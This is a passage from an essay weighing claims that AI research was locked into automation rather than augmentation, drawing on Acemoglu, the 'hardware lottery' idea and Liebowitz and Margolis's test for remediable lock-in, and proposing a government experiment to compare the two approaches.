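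Acemoglu's account is too simple, since DARPA's largest AI programme of the 1980s included assistants for pilots and naval officers. Personal computers are also an odd example of a rejected path, because they succeeded. Their success shows that research on assisting people could flourish beside AI, but not that it could have produced machines that translate or write programs. Laboratories pursuing AGI built the chat assistants that come closest to what Licklider wanted.

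A good approach can fail for lack of money or suitable machines, so the alternatives did not necessarily lose because they were worse. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues give the example of deep learning, whose revival after decades of neglect depended partly on what the computer scientist Sara Hooker calls a "hardware lottery", the luck of having suitable chips. A historian writing in 1990 could have described neural networks as an approach that researchers had tried and found inadequate.

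To justify intervention, critics often need to make the stronger claim that early choices locked the field in. The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis showed in 1995 why this is hard to establish. Early events can shape an outcome without making it worse, or make it worse in ways nobody could have known at the time. Liebowitz and Margolis counted an outcome as a remediable mistake only if people could have recognised something better and achieved it at an acceptable cost.

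AI's methods fail this test for lock-in, because researchers moved from other approaches to deep learning within a few years of 2012. Its aims have lasted much longer, but perhaps only because researchers kept wanting the same things. Acemoglu and colleagues make a better case that business models are locked in. Companies that are good at selling automation keep selling it, and start-ups build what those companies will buy. But the evidence for this is mostly informal, and the cost of switching looks low when the same model can assist workers or replace them.

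Scale is a more likely source of lock-in. Companies have spent enormous sums on chips and data centres suited to large neural networks, and a promising method that ran badly on them might never get a fair trial. That is a good reason for governments to support several lines of research, including unfashionable ones, but a much weaker reason to choose augmentation over automation.

A government could test the claim about augmentation. It could give several well-equipped groups ten years to build AI systems with nurses or teachers, and give similar groups the same money to automate the same work. If the first approach produced better care or teaching at a similar cost and employers still didn't adopt it, critics would have much stronger evidence that the market is neglecting a workable approach.
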